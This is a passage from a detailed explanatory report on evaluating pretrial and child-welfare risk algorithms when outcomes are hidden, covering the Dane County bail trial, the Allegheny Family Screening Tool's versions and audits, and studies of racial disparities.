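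Suppose released defendants with files like those of the 40 failed 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds for the 40 could be anywhere between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, a failure rate of 11% to 33%. That means 4 to 13 failures, for a total of 59 to 68, and the algorithm beats the strict judge throughout that range. The strict judge would match the algorithm only if 29 of the 40 would have failed. That requires a Γ of about 10.5, so a critic of the algorithm would have to argue that the judge's courtroom impressions were that informative.

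Researchers can't determine the right value of Γ from the data. They have to choose it using knowledge of the setting or outside evidence, such as the New York finding that judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. The advantage over imputation is that readers can see how strong an assumption the conclusion needs.

Mansouri applies the method to "tail risk", the average size of a model's worst errors, because these errors may be concentrated among the people whose outcomes are hidden. Mansouri also works out which missing outcomes are most worth obtaining. In an experiment that concealed known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in order of priority removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when the labels were chosen at random. Courts can make less use of this than hospitals or lenders with incomplete records, because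 no other database contains a jailed defendant's missing outcome, and a court can observe whether defendants would appear only by releasing them.

The records can sometimes show that an algorithm could be improved, even without any assumptions about the missing outcomes. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no alternative improves accuracy for either of two groups, or fairness between them, without making another of these worse. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a test of whether an existing algorithm could be on this frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, the paper constructs a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

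Suppose judges released 95% of defendants with each of two kinds of file, and 5% of those released with the first kind failed, compared with 60% for the second. Even if every jailed defendant with the first kind would have failed, the overall failure rate for that kind would be below 10%. For the second kind, it would be at least 57% even if none of the jailed defendants would have failed. An algorithm that jails everyone with the safer file and releases everyone with the riskier one is therefore making a mistake, whatever the jailed defendants would have done. If each racial group has equal numbers of the two files, swapping the decisions improves accuracy for both groups and leaves their jailing rates unchanged.

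The paper is motivated by legal disputes. US employment law can forbid a selection procedure if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory effect, and a court can't fairly judge that from accuracy figures that leave out everyone the procedure rejected. However, the paper's guarantee avoids assumptions about selection only when accuracy is measured by classification errors and fairness by comparing the groups' decision rates. For other measures, the paper assumes that recorded facts explain which outcomes are missing, so unobserved factors become a problem again.

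### Showing judges the score at random

All of these methods reuse decisions that judges made for other reasons. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly selected subset of bail hearings. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court, of new criminal activity and of new violent criminal activity. A fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations, such as the county's tolerance for risk, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit.

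The judge made every decision in the trial, so the algorithm never decided anyone's bail. The trial still had selective labels, because nobody knows what a defendant who got cash bail would have done if given a signature bond. Randomization solves this problem for one important comparison.

Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases. Without the score, judges give 750 people a signature bond, of whom 150 fail to appear and 600 appear. With the score, they give 740 people a signature bond, of whom 130 fail to appear and 610 appear. Judges who saw the score therefore made 20 fewer errors of leniency.

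An error of harshness is a case where a defendant got cash bail but would have appeared without it. Let N be the number of defendants who would appear without cash bail. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. There are N − 600 harsh errors without the score and N − 610 with it. N cancels in the subtraction, so the score prevented 10 harsh errors. The overall improvement is 30 errors per 1,000 cases.

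This calculation works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. That might not hold if a judge told a defendant about a high score, because hearing it could change the defendant's behavior. D'Amour adds that one defendant's outcome must not depend on decisions about others. The trial would also understate the score's effect if seeing scores in some cases changed how a judge thought about the rest.

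In Dane County, the score changed little.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often when they saw it, but their misclassification rate didn't change. These are interim results from one county, so they don't rule out a small benefit or a larger one elsewhere.

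Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if bail decisions had followed the PSA alone. The trial can only give a range for this, since the PSA would have released some people who got cash bail. The range was still informative because in 69% of disagreements across the two halves of the trial, the PSA recommended cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond, so the court could see how the defendant behaved. Combining the halves narrows the range further. D'Amour notes that this improves on the older practice of comparing an algorithm only with the most lenient set of human decisions.

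The PSA alone made significantly more errors than the judges in predicting who would miss a court date or commit a new violent crime. In particular, it tended to recommend cash bail for more people who would have done neither. A large language model also classified defendants less well than the judges did.

The Dane County study and the New York study, in which an algorithm easily beat the judges, tested different tools in different ways, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a flexible model on local cases and compared it with judges at the same release rate. The PSA uses a few inputs, and Dane County's formula recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it. When most defendants would appear in court without cash bail, a harsher rule tends to make more errors overall, even if it ranks defendants well by risk. The Dane County result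 is good evidence against following that county's recommendations automatically, but weaker evidence about how well the PSA ranks defendants.

The result also depends on how much weight each error gets. A simple misclassification rate gives equal weight to jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who fails. These errors harm different people, and D'Amour considers it an advantage of the trial's framework that evaluators must state how they weigh them.

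### What happens to simulated gains in real courts

Kleinberg and colleagues said that their simulation didn't describe a realistic policy. Judges would use an algorithm as an aid and might ignore it, and the study didn't try to predict how often that would happen. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by less than six percentage points, so even an excellent score could have had only a modest effect there.

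*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examines what happened when judges began to use risk scores in felony sentencing. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier research may have mistaken this kind of leniency for bad prediction.

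That criticism applies less directly to bail. A sentencing judge may properly decide that a young person is less to blame, but a bail judge must by law consider only what the defendant would do if released. Bail judges may still be reluctant to jail a teenager. If so, some of what Kleinberg and colleagues count as error is deliberate, and a better score wouldn't remove it.

### Refitting and revalidating tools already in use

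A fixed formula like Dane County's doesn't learn from the decisions it influences. A feedback loop could begin when developers refit a tool on recent cases. It could also affect revalidation, in which evaluators check whether an unchanged tool's scores still predict outcomes. Neither the New York simulation nor the Dane County trial followed a tool through refitting or revalidation. They don't show how often agencies refit pretrial tools on data the tools influenced, or how agencies revalidate them.

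Suppose 400 of every 1,000 defendants with a high score would fail to appear if released. Before a court adopts the tool, its judges release 500 of every 1,000, and 175 of those fail to appear, or 35%. After adoption, the judges become wary of high scores and release only the 200 who make the best impression in court. Of these, 40 fail to appear, or 20%. Only the judges' choices have changed, but an evaluator who looks at released defendants alone will conclude that high-scoring defendants have become much safer, or that the tool exaggerates their risk.

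If developers refit the tool on these records, it will give similar defendants a lower score. Judges who trust the new score may release more of them, and the next batch of records will then show more failures. To tell whether the increase comes from these releases or from a change in defendants' behavior, an evaluator would need to compare judges of different leniency again, or withhold the score in a random subset of cases, as Dane County did.

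## What does the Allegheny child-welfare tool learn from?

Allegheny County has rebuilt its child-welfare tool several times since 2016. The bail studies don't follow a tool through rebuilds, but the county, the developers and outside auditors have published enough to trace most of the data this one was trained on.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool matters for only some reports. When a teacher, doctor or neighbor reports a child, state staff first classify the allegation. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of abuse and severe neglect, so the county has a choice only about the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens to these remaining reports. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

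1. A call screener takes down the allegations and lists the people in the household. She can look them up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and other services.
2. She runs the tool, which uses those records to give each child in the home a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the children in the developers' data, so a 20 puts a child in the riskiest 5%. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.
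3. If that score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16, the screen shows the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, it shows "low-risk protocol" and defaults to dismissal.
4. The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it. Supervisors can override either default. In an early study they overrode about a quarter of the high-risk ones.
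5. If the county screens the report in, an investigator from a different office visits the home without seeing the score. The agency may then close the matter, offer services or open a case, and a judge may order the child's removal.

For each child, the tool predicts the probability that a judge will order removal from the home within two years if the county screens the report in. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years." Removal and harm are different events, since many harmed children stay at home, some with help from the agency, and some removals may be mistakes. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of the department, was more candid with the Associated Press (2017), saying that the department's real concern was serious abuse and neglect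 but that no perfect predictor of those existed.

### What the screening decision hides

Between January 2010 and September 2019, the county screened in for investigation 44.4% of the 79,725 neglect reports that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. Nobody knows what an investigation would have led to in the other roughly 44,000. The county didn't normally tell screeners what happened to the families, so they couldn't learn even from the cases they sent on.

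A child in a dismissed report may still be removed later, because someone may report the family again, and the county knows when this happens. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) reports that, for 2010 to 2014, 13% of screened-in children and 5% of screened-out children entered foster care within two years. But the 5% is the removal rate after dismissal, and the tool's target is the removal rate after an investigation. Investigating the dismissed reports might have turned up grounds for removal, or brought help that made removal unnecessary.

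The developers therefore left dismissed reports out when they trained the removal model. For the second version, they started with 82,211 records, each covering one child in one report, and kept the 45,801 that the county had screened in (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). But the county applies the model to all reports. If screeners chose families who sounded worse on the phone than their files suggested, the scores will be too high for the families they would have dismissed, much as contraband scores were too high for pedestrians the police would not have searched.

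Inconsistent screening kept this problem smaller than it might have been. Allegheny County DHS reports that before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county regards both as failings, and they may well have been for the families. But they gave the developers overlap, meaning that low-risk and high-risk families both had a fair chance of being investigated and therefore labeled.

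The defaults change which families get labels. Suppose that, without them, screeners investigate 750 of every 1,000 high-scoring reports, and 375 of those lead to removal (50%). They investigate 480 of every 1,000 low-scoring reports, and 5 of those lead to removal (1%). The high-risk default adds 150 investigations of reports that sounded less worrying on the phone, and 30 of these lead to removal. The low-risk default limits investigations of low-scoring reports to the 100 most alarming, and 3 of these lead to removal.

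| | Investigated | Removals | Rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores, no default | 750 | 375 | 50% |
| High scores, with default | 900 | 405 | 45% |
| Low scores, no default | 480 | 5 | 1% |
| Low scores, with default | 100 | 3 | 3% |

A model trained on the new records would rate high-scoring families as safer than before and low-scoring families as riskier, although no family has changed. The 45% is a better estimate than the one it replaces because it reflects more of the high-scoring group. The 3% is a worse estimate and is based on only three removals. If some kind of family began to do badly while still scoring low, the developers would have little data to help them notice.

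A default could also affect later scores without retraining. An investigation may add to a family's child-welfare history, and the tool uses that history as an input the next time someone reports the family.

### What each version learned from

| Version | In use from | Outcome it predicted | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | Removal if screened in; a new report if screened out | Reports from 2010 to 2014 |
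| 2 | Late 2018 | Removal if screened in | Screened-in reports from April 2010 to July 2014 |
| 3 | July 2019 or later (accounts differ) | Removal if screened in | Unclear |

The first version used two logistic regressions, models that turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. One predicted removal within two years for children whose reports the county screened in. The other predicted a new report within two years for children whose reports it screened out. The screener saw only the highest score. If an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, she saw a 15 and couldn't tell which event it referred to.

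Version 2 dropped the new-report model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that a high score could reflect a custody dispute or another situation that led to repeated calls about the same issue. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so the model overrepresented Black children. Screeners found its high-scoring cases less convincing, and it added nothing to the removal model when the developers compared scores with hospital injuries.

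Those are good reasons, but the change removed the new-report model, which was the only part of the tool that learned from dismissed reports and which predicted something the agency doesn't decide. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services relies partly on the fact that new reports come from the community to answer the charge that the tool merely predicts the county's own decisions. After 2018, the tool learned only from families the agency had investigated, and every label recorded whether a court had then removed the child.

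The county also defends using removal as a label, calling it "reasonably independent" of its child-welfare system because a judge decides and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. That is a fair answer to the concern that one caseworker's prejudice could create a label, but removal still doesn't measure harm, because a judge normally sees only families the agency has already investigated.

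Version 2 also switched to LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of many weak predictors to zero. It kept 126 of 451 candidate inputs. The developers added birth records and the type of allegation, which screeners had always relied on but the first version had left out. They dropped public-benefit records because the data had changed over time. Among screened-in children, the new model gave a child who was later removed from home a higher score than one who wasn't about 76% of the time (74% for Black children, 77% for others). The county first reported 77% to 78% for the old version but later corrected this to 70%, because the developers had let some siblings be split between the training and test data.

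According to the developers, neither of these models learned from decisions that the tool had influenced. For version 2, the newest reports date from July 2014, and the developers followed outcomes until July 31, 2016, just before the tool went live in August.

What happened after that is unclear. Rittenhouse and colleagues mention an update in January 2019, after a change in the available data, and date version 3 to July 2019. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) dates the full use of the LASSO tool to October 27, 2019. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), uses the name "version 3" differently again. It describes the model in use in July 2021 as "V2.1", a slight revision of version 2, and places version 3 later. The county gave the auditors case data from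 2010 to 2014, very similar to version 2's, but they didn't have the training data for version 3. These accounts don't establish whether version 3 learned from cases that earlier versions had helped decide. If it did, the shift in the invented example could already be in its scores.

### Do high scores go with hospital injuries?

The developers knew that a model trained on removals might predict the agency's response instead of danger to children. To check, they linked the county's records to those of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. The hospital treats injured children whether or not a call screener opened an investigation, so the test could include children from dismissed reports. The test also used data from before the tool's launch.

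Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children whose reports met version 2's high-risk criteria with all the others, and they report the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a later hospital visit were 73% higher in the high-risk group.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
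| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

This is the best evidence that the score carries information about harm and not just about the agency, but the links are moderate, and they are weaker for Black children on every kind of injury. In the county's figures for the first version of the tool, children with a removal score of 20 were 21 times as likely as those with a score of 1 to have a hospital visit for suicide or a self-inflicted injury. The rates were 0.65% and 0.03%, so more than 99% of the top-scoring children had no such visit.

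The table includes cancer as a check, because maltreatment doesn't cause it and a score that picks out maltreated children shouldn't predict it. The developers see no strong link, and for all children together the 95% confidence interval (0.95 to 1.61) includes 1, which means no difference. But for children who aren't Black, the cancer ratio is larger than the ratio for injury from abuse, and its interval (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may be a fluke. It may also mean that high scores partly reflect poor health or more use of this hospital, which would then explain some of the link between scores and injuries too.

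The test also covers only part of what the agency is looking for. Most of the reports the tool advises on allege neglect, and a child can go hungry or unsupervised for years without an injury that needs hospital treatment. "Injury from abuse" is also not a neutral measurement. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies in which doctors were more likely to report suspected abuse when the child was Black and more likely to miss it when the child was white.

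### Letting screeners' agreement fill the gaps

De-Arteaga and colleagues applied their idea of filling in missing labels from experts' consistent decisions to the county's dismissed reports, rather than looking for an outside outcome. They trained one model to predict whether a screener would investigate a report. If the predicted chance of investigation was below 5%, they added the report to the training data with the label "no removal". They then trained the removal model on the enlarged set.

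Adding the screeners' labels made almost no difference to accuracy in an experiment using the first report about each of 47,305 Allegheny children from 2010 to 2014. Screeners' decisions were so hard to predict that few dismissed reports had less than a 5% chance of an investigation, and the ordinary removal model already gave those reports fairly low scores. The researchers then altered the data so that every report with a 90% chance or less of an investigation counted as dismissed and harmless. The ordinary model now did badly on the dismissed reports, and testing it only on labeled cases didn't reveal the errors. Adding the screeners' labels corrected them, but it was guaranteed to, because the altered data made the screeners right about every dismissal. The real data suggest that families whom screeners consistently dismissed were not a large source of error before 2016.

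In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) later used agreement for a different purpose, to capture kinds of risk that don't end in removal. Only one screener handles each call, so they had to infer agreement. They again predicted the screeners' decisions, then calculated how much each prediction depended on any one screener's past cases. If a prediction was confident and didn't depend mainly on a few screeners, they treated it as a shared judgment and used the decision as the label. Otherwise, they used removal.

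They tested the result on two outcomes that none of the models had been trained on: whether the investigator found the allegations substantiated, and whether the agency offered the family services. A model trained only on removals often failed to rank these cases highly. A model trained only on screeners' decisions ranked them much better but was worse at predicting removal. The mixed model improved on the removal model for substantiation and services and predicted removal about as well. Screeners were evidently responding to problems that removal, the county's chosen label, leaves out. The researchers warn that if screeners followed predicted removal too closely, the agency could neglect children whom other help would protect, and families could start to see a visit as the first step toward losing a child.

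But substantiation and services are also agency decisions, so the mixed model may have learned what the agency tends to act on as well as what endangers children. A prejudice shared among screeners would do more damage. In a simulation with emergency-room data, De-Arteaga and colleagues made every expert turn away every woman. Given one patient who needed priority and one who didn't, the mixed model then ranked the first higher only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained on outcomes alone. Its accuracy held up when only half of the experts turned away every woman, or when all of them turned away 80% of the women who needed priority. In the Allegheny data, mixing in screeners' judgments barely changed the racial makeup of the top-scoring quarter of calls, of which 50% involved a Black child, compared with 49% under the removal model.

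Both studies used decisions made before the tool was in use. The same method would be riskier on recent data, because screeners who accept the tool's default will agree with one another whatever they think of the family. A developer could mistake that agreement for human expertise and train the next model on decisions the old model had influenced.

### The ACLU audit and the county's answers

The ACLU auditors retrained and tested the tool on the county's data to see how much particular design choices mattered. They asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when they published. The county's answers on these points come mostly from its other publications.

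One design choice is to show screeners only the highest score in a household. About 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 1 − 0.85³, or 39%, chance of containing at least one such child. Siblings share parents and therefore records, so the real figure is lower, but larger families are still more likely to have a high score. Individual children's scores were distributed similarly in Black and other families, except at 1 and 20. When only the highest score counted, 33% of Black households would have fallen under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20% of others. Family size doesn't explain all of this difference, since Black households also scored higher on average than others with the same number of children. The developers had generally reported accuracy for individual children, although screeners see only the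 household's highest score.

The county has a reasonable case for looking at the whole household. Its staff must assess every child in a report, as they had to before the tool was introduced, and the county describes the choice of which child to list as the victim as "somewhat arbitrary." Showing only that child's score could hide a sibling in danger. Showing every child's score would also avoid this, but it would give a busy screener more to read.

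The racial gap alone doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, because the groups may differ in the dangers their children face. The removal data can't establish whether they do, since they also reflect how the agency treats each group. The hospital comparison gives the auditors some support, because a high-risk label was associated with a smaller increase in injuries for Black children than for others, although more Black households would get the label.

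The auditors also question how anyone can measure the tool's errors when its predictions are checked against removals that the tool itself influences. The county can reply that investigators don't see the score, so a high number can't directly persuade them that a child is in danger. But the score can still affect removals by influencing which families the county investigates. A family investigated because of its score can lose a child whom the agency would otherwise not have visited.

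The audit's third target is the inputs that record whether someone in the household has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation. A parent who spent one night in jail and was never convicted is flagged permanently. The jail flag applied to 65% of Black households in the data and 40% of other households, and the juvenile-probation flag applied to 27% and 9%, respectively. Behavioral-health records raise a similar problem. Some people with otherwise identical inputs scored up to three points higher because the alleged perpetrator had used public behavioral-health services, while families who pay for private care are unlikely to appear in those records.

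When the auditors retrained the model without the "ever" inputs, the chance that it ranked a child who was removed above one who was not fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%. The racial gap in recommended investigations also shrank only slightly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6 among households with five or more people on the report. So the county could drop these inputs and still predict removal almost as well, but most of the disparity would remain.

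The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has said that every input has significant predictive power. That is compatible with the auditors' result, because when inputs overlap, the model can recover most of a removed input's information from the rest. The county leaves race out of the model but concedes that criminal-justice history may introduce institutional bias, and says that monitoring should continue. It also says that a score changes with the underlying data, and that the law requires old maltreatment reports to be deleted (unfounded ones after a year and 120 days). But those deletion rules don't cover the jail and probation records that the auditors object to.

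In 2024, Allegheny County DHS called fears about opaque algorithms and misuse of data understandable, but argued that many objections from parents, lawyers and social workers did not appear justified, because studies had found smaller racial gaps after the tool's adoption. Rittenhouse and colleagues likewise compare the tool with the screeners who worked without it. The auditors mostly compared the tool with other ways of building it, so a narrower racial gap than in 2015 would not address their point that the county could have made different choices with little downside.

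## What changed for families once Allegheny used the tool?

Allegheny County investigated about 45% of the reports it was free to dismiss, both before and after it introduced the screening tool in August 2016, but the mix of families it investigated changed. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared screeners' decisions from January 2015 to July 2016 with those from August 2016 to December 2017. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among reports that met the tool's high-risk cutoff and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

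It is harder to say whether families were better off. The county never withheld the score from a random group of families, so evaluators have mostly compared the years before and after the launch, but other policies also changed over that period. Many of the evaluators also have ties to the tool, including Chouldechova, who is one of its developers.

### What the county's evaluators found

The county hired two Stanford researchers who had not built the tool to evaluate it. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. Their main method, interrupted time series, projects the earlier trend forward and measures how much later results differ from it.

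In the evaluation, an investigation counted as accurate if the agency took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days. The accuracy of investigations rose after the launch, then lost part of the gain, which faded faster for Black children. A dismissal counted as accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days. The accuracy of dismissals may have fallen slightly, mostly for children aged 4 to 6, but the county had also just stopped requiring home checks for that age group, which may explain the fall. The share of reports investigated stopped falling after the launch. Decisions became no more consistent among 11 screeners with enough cases to compare, although the group was probably too small to show a modest change.

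Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarizes a second phase of research, in which the same researchers compared the period before the launch with October 2019 to March 2021. They also tracked abuse reports, which the county investigates whatever the score. After the launch, the agency opened a case for 20% fewer of the children it investigated over neglect. The rate also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, so the tool may not explain the drop. Repeat reports fell for neglect cases and rose for abuse cases, which is more favorable to the tool. Removals within six months also fell significantly after neglect investigations, while the drop for abuse cases was smaller and could have been chance.

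The summary reports that the racial gap in neglect investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but it doesn't mark either change as statistically significant. Most of the later period also overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers could adjust for only statistically.

### The gap between Black and white families

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied nearly 80,000 neglect reports, with a study period that ends in September 2019 to exclude the pandemic. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract, still work with the county, and disclose interests in a data-analytics company.

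The researchers measured how much more often the county investigated reports involving Black children than reports involving only white children, and how that gap changed after the tool launched in August 2016. Their method assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The gap showed no consistent trend in the years before the launch, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

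The gap was 10.9 percentage points before the launch and then fell by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar characteristics and the same score, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. The largest change was among reports that scored 18 or more, where it fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. The high-risk default probably accounts for much of the reduction. The yearly figures support this, because the gap across all reports fell sharply in 2016 and then partly reopened, while the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted.

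De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose study period ended in December 2017, also found that investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. They judged the change too small to call a reduction in disparity.

The evidence on removals is weaker. Before the launch, a report involving a Black child was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to be followed by a removal within three months. Using abuse reports as a comparison group, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool cut this gap by 1.7 points, or 48%. The standard error is 0.9 points, so the true reduction could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 3.5 points. The county's 2023 summary cites a 73% reduction from an earlier draft of the study.

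Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool disproportionately added white families at high risk of removal to the investigations, so the gap could have narrowed without courts removing fewer Black children. If the children in those white families were in danger, the change is a gain, but it comes from more intervention in white families.

### Can removals show that decisions improved?

Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error to check whether screening got better as well as more equal. A false negative is a report that the county dismissed but that was followed within six months by a court removing a child. A false positive is an investigation that did not lead to a removal within six months or, under a second definition, did not substantiate any allegation. False negatives fell after the tool's launch, as did false positives under both definitions.

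| Per 1,000 neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed, then a removal | 15.0 | 11.7 | 30.2 | 27.0 |
| Investigated, no removal | 370 | 356 | 428 | 412 |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

Removal is also an official decision, and an investigation can lead to it. Suppose the county dismisses 100 high-scoring reports, and courts remove a child in 10 of those cases within six months. If the county instead investigates all 100 and courts remove the same 10 children, the false negatives drop from 10 to zero, although no child's outcome has changed. If the investigations also lead courts to remove 5 more children who would have been safe at home, those 5 investigations still count as correct.

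Rittenhouse and colleagues' measure treats every removal as a response to real maltreatment, though they acknowledge that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased. They argue that a comparison over time is still informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often such mistakes happen. That is plausible for any given family, since investigators don't see the score. But mistaken removals may be more common in some kinds of families than in others, and the tool changes the mix of families investigated, so the overall rate of mistakes could still change.

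False positives offer a partial check on whether the county merely investigated more people, which would have produced more of them. They fell for neglect reports but rose on both definitions for abuse reports, so a general trend toward more removals or substantiations doesn't explain the fall. In the highest-scoring group, however, investigations without a removal became more common. Whether this harmed those families depends on whether they got useful help or only an alarming visit.

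They also estimated how differently the county treated Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they define as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody knows this for a child whose family the county investigated, and screeners don't appear to receive calls at random, so the estimates are ranges. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children with the same potential. Afterward, the difference was 6.2 to 7.2 points.

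This addresses the objection that the original gap may have reflected real differences in danger. The problem with removals remains, because the potential for maltreatment is still defined by foster care placement. If courts remove Black children on weaker evidence, a Black child and a white child with the same measured potential are not in equal danger, and the estimates probably understate the disparity. Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar results when they used later investigations instead, but those are also agency decisions.

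The method comes from a study of Michigan by the economist Jason Baron and colleagues. They found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that disparity. If Allegheny is similar, even a perfect screening tool would leave most of the disparity in place, because it arises from later decisions by investigators and courts.

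Health records are better evidence because the agency doesn't produce them. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children with scores just above the cutoff where investigation becomes the default with those just below it. The two groups should be similar apart from the default. In the two months after a report, children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care, and the pattern held across racial groups. This is good evidence that investigations helped some families near the cutoff, at least briefly.

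The same investigations made it more likely that a parent would go to jail. The researchers take this as a sign that investigators also detect crime in the home. A new jail record could then raise the family's score the next time someone reports them.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied a fault in the first version of the tool. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for facts about a family when the correct value was different. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners did.

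Screeners chose an investigation about 30% of the time when the screen correctly showed a score between 11 and 15, but almost 60% of the time when it showed a score in that range and the correct score was higher. They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They chose an investigation for 66% of all the reports that the software flagged as high-risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The 57% rate is still above the overall rate of 45%, so some families may have had a visit because of a software error. Below the top range of scores, screeners treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were right.

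Screeners could correct for the fault without noticing it, because they had heard the call and could look up accurate information in the family's records. Later decisions suggest that their judgment was sound. Among investigated families in the 11-to-15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Opening a case is also an agency decision, but the faulty score played no direct part in it.

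All this happened soon after the launch, when screeners had experience working without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who learn the job with the tool might be worse at spotting its errors.

### What overrides did to racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the county would have made by following the score alone. They concluded that the score alone would have produced larger racial disparities, and that screeners reduced them by overriding it. In a GroupLens blog post of the same title (2022), one of the researchers describes a worker who checked a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said that a prison term from ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today," but the tool's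 jail flag never expires.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to run without people. Their objection is fair if someone uses the result to claim that the tool made Allegheny's decisions more unequal. The two studies are compatible, because screeners using the tool can produce a smaller gap than either the screeners or the tool would alone.

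The comparison still matters for deciding how strongly a default should influence decisions. In the American Civil Liberties Union's audit, Black households were 13 percentage points more likely than others to meet the high-risk criteria. If a county investigated exactly the households that met the criteria, it would treat families with the same score identically but still have that racial gap. A default can therefore narrow the gap among high-scoring families, as it seems to have done in Allegheny, even though a rule that relied on the score for everyone widened the gap overall.

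### A randomized trial in Colorado

A randomized trial in a large Colorado county provides stronger evidence about giving workers a score. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran the trial with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022 and report it in *Better Together*. Vaithianathan's research center built the tool, and the trial belongs to a research program that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. For a random set of households, they could also see a score much like Allegheny's. They could ignore it, and no score triggered a default decision. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which covered both investigated and dismissed families.

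Injury admissions were 21% lower when teams had access to the score, at about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, for which the corresponding probability is 4.6%. Grimon and Mills had registered the six components in advance but not the index, and a simple count of the visits gives a weaker result. These results are encouraging, but another trial could easily find a smaller benefit. The trial found no effect on removals, but it had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting even a 15% change.

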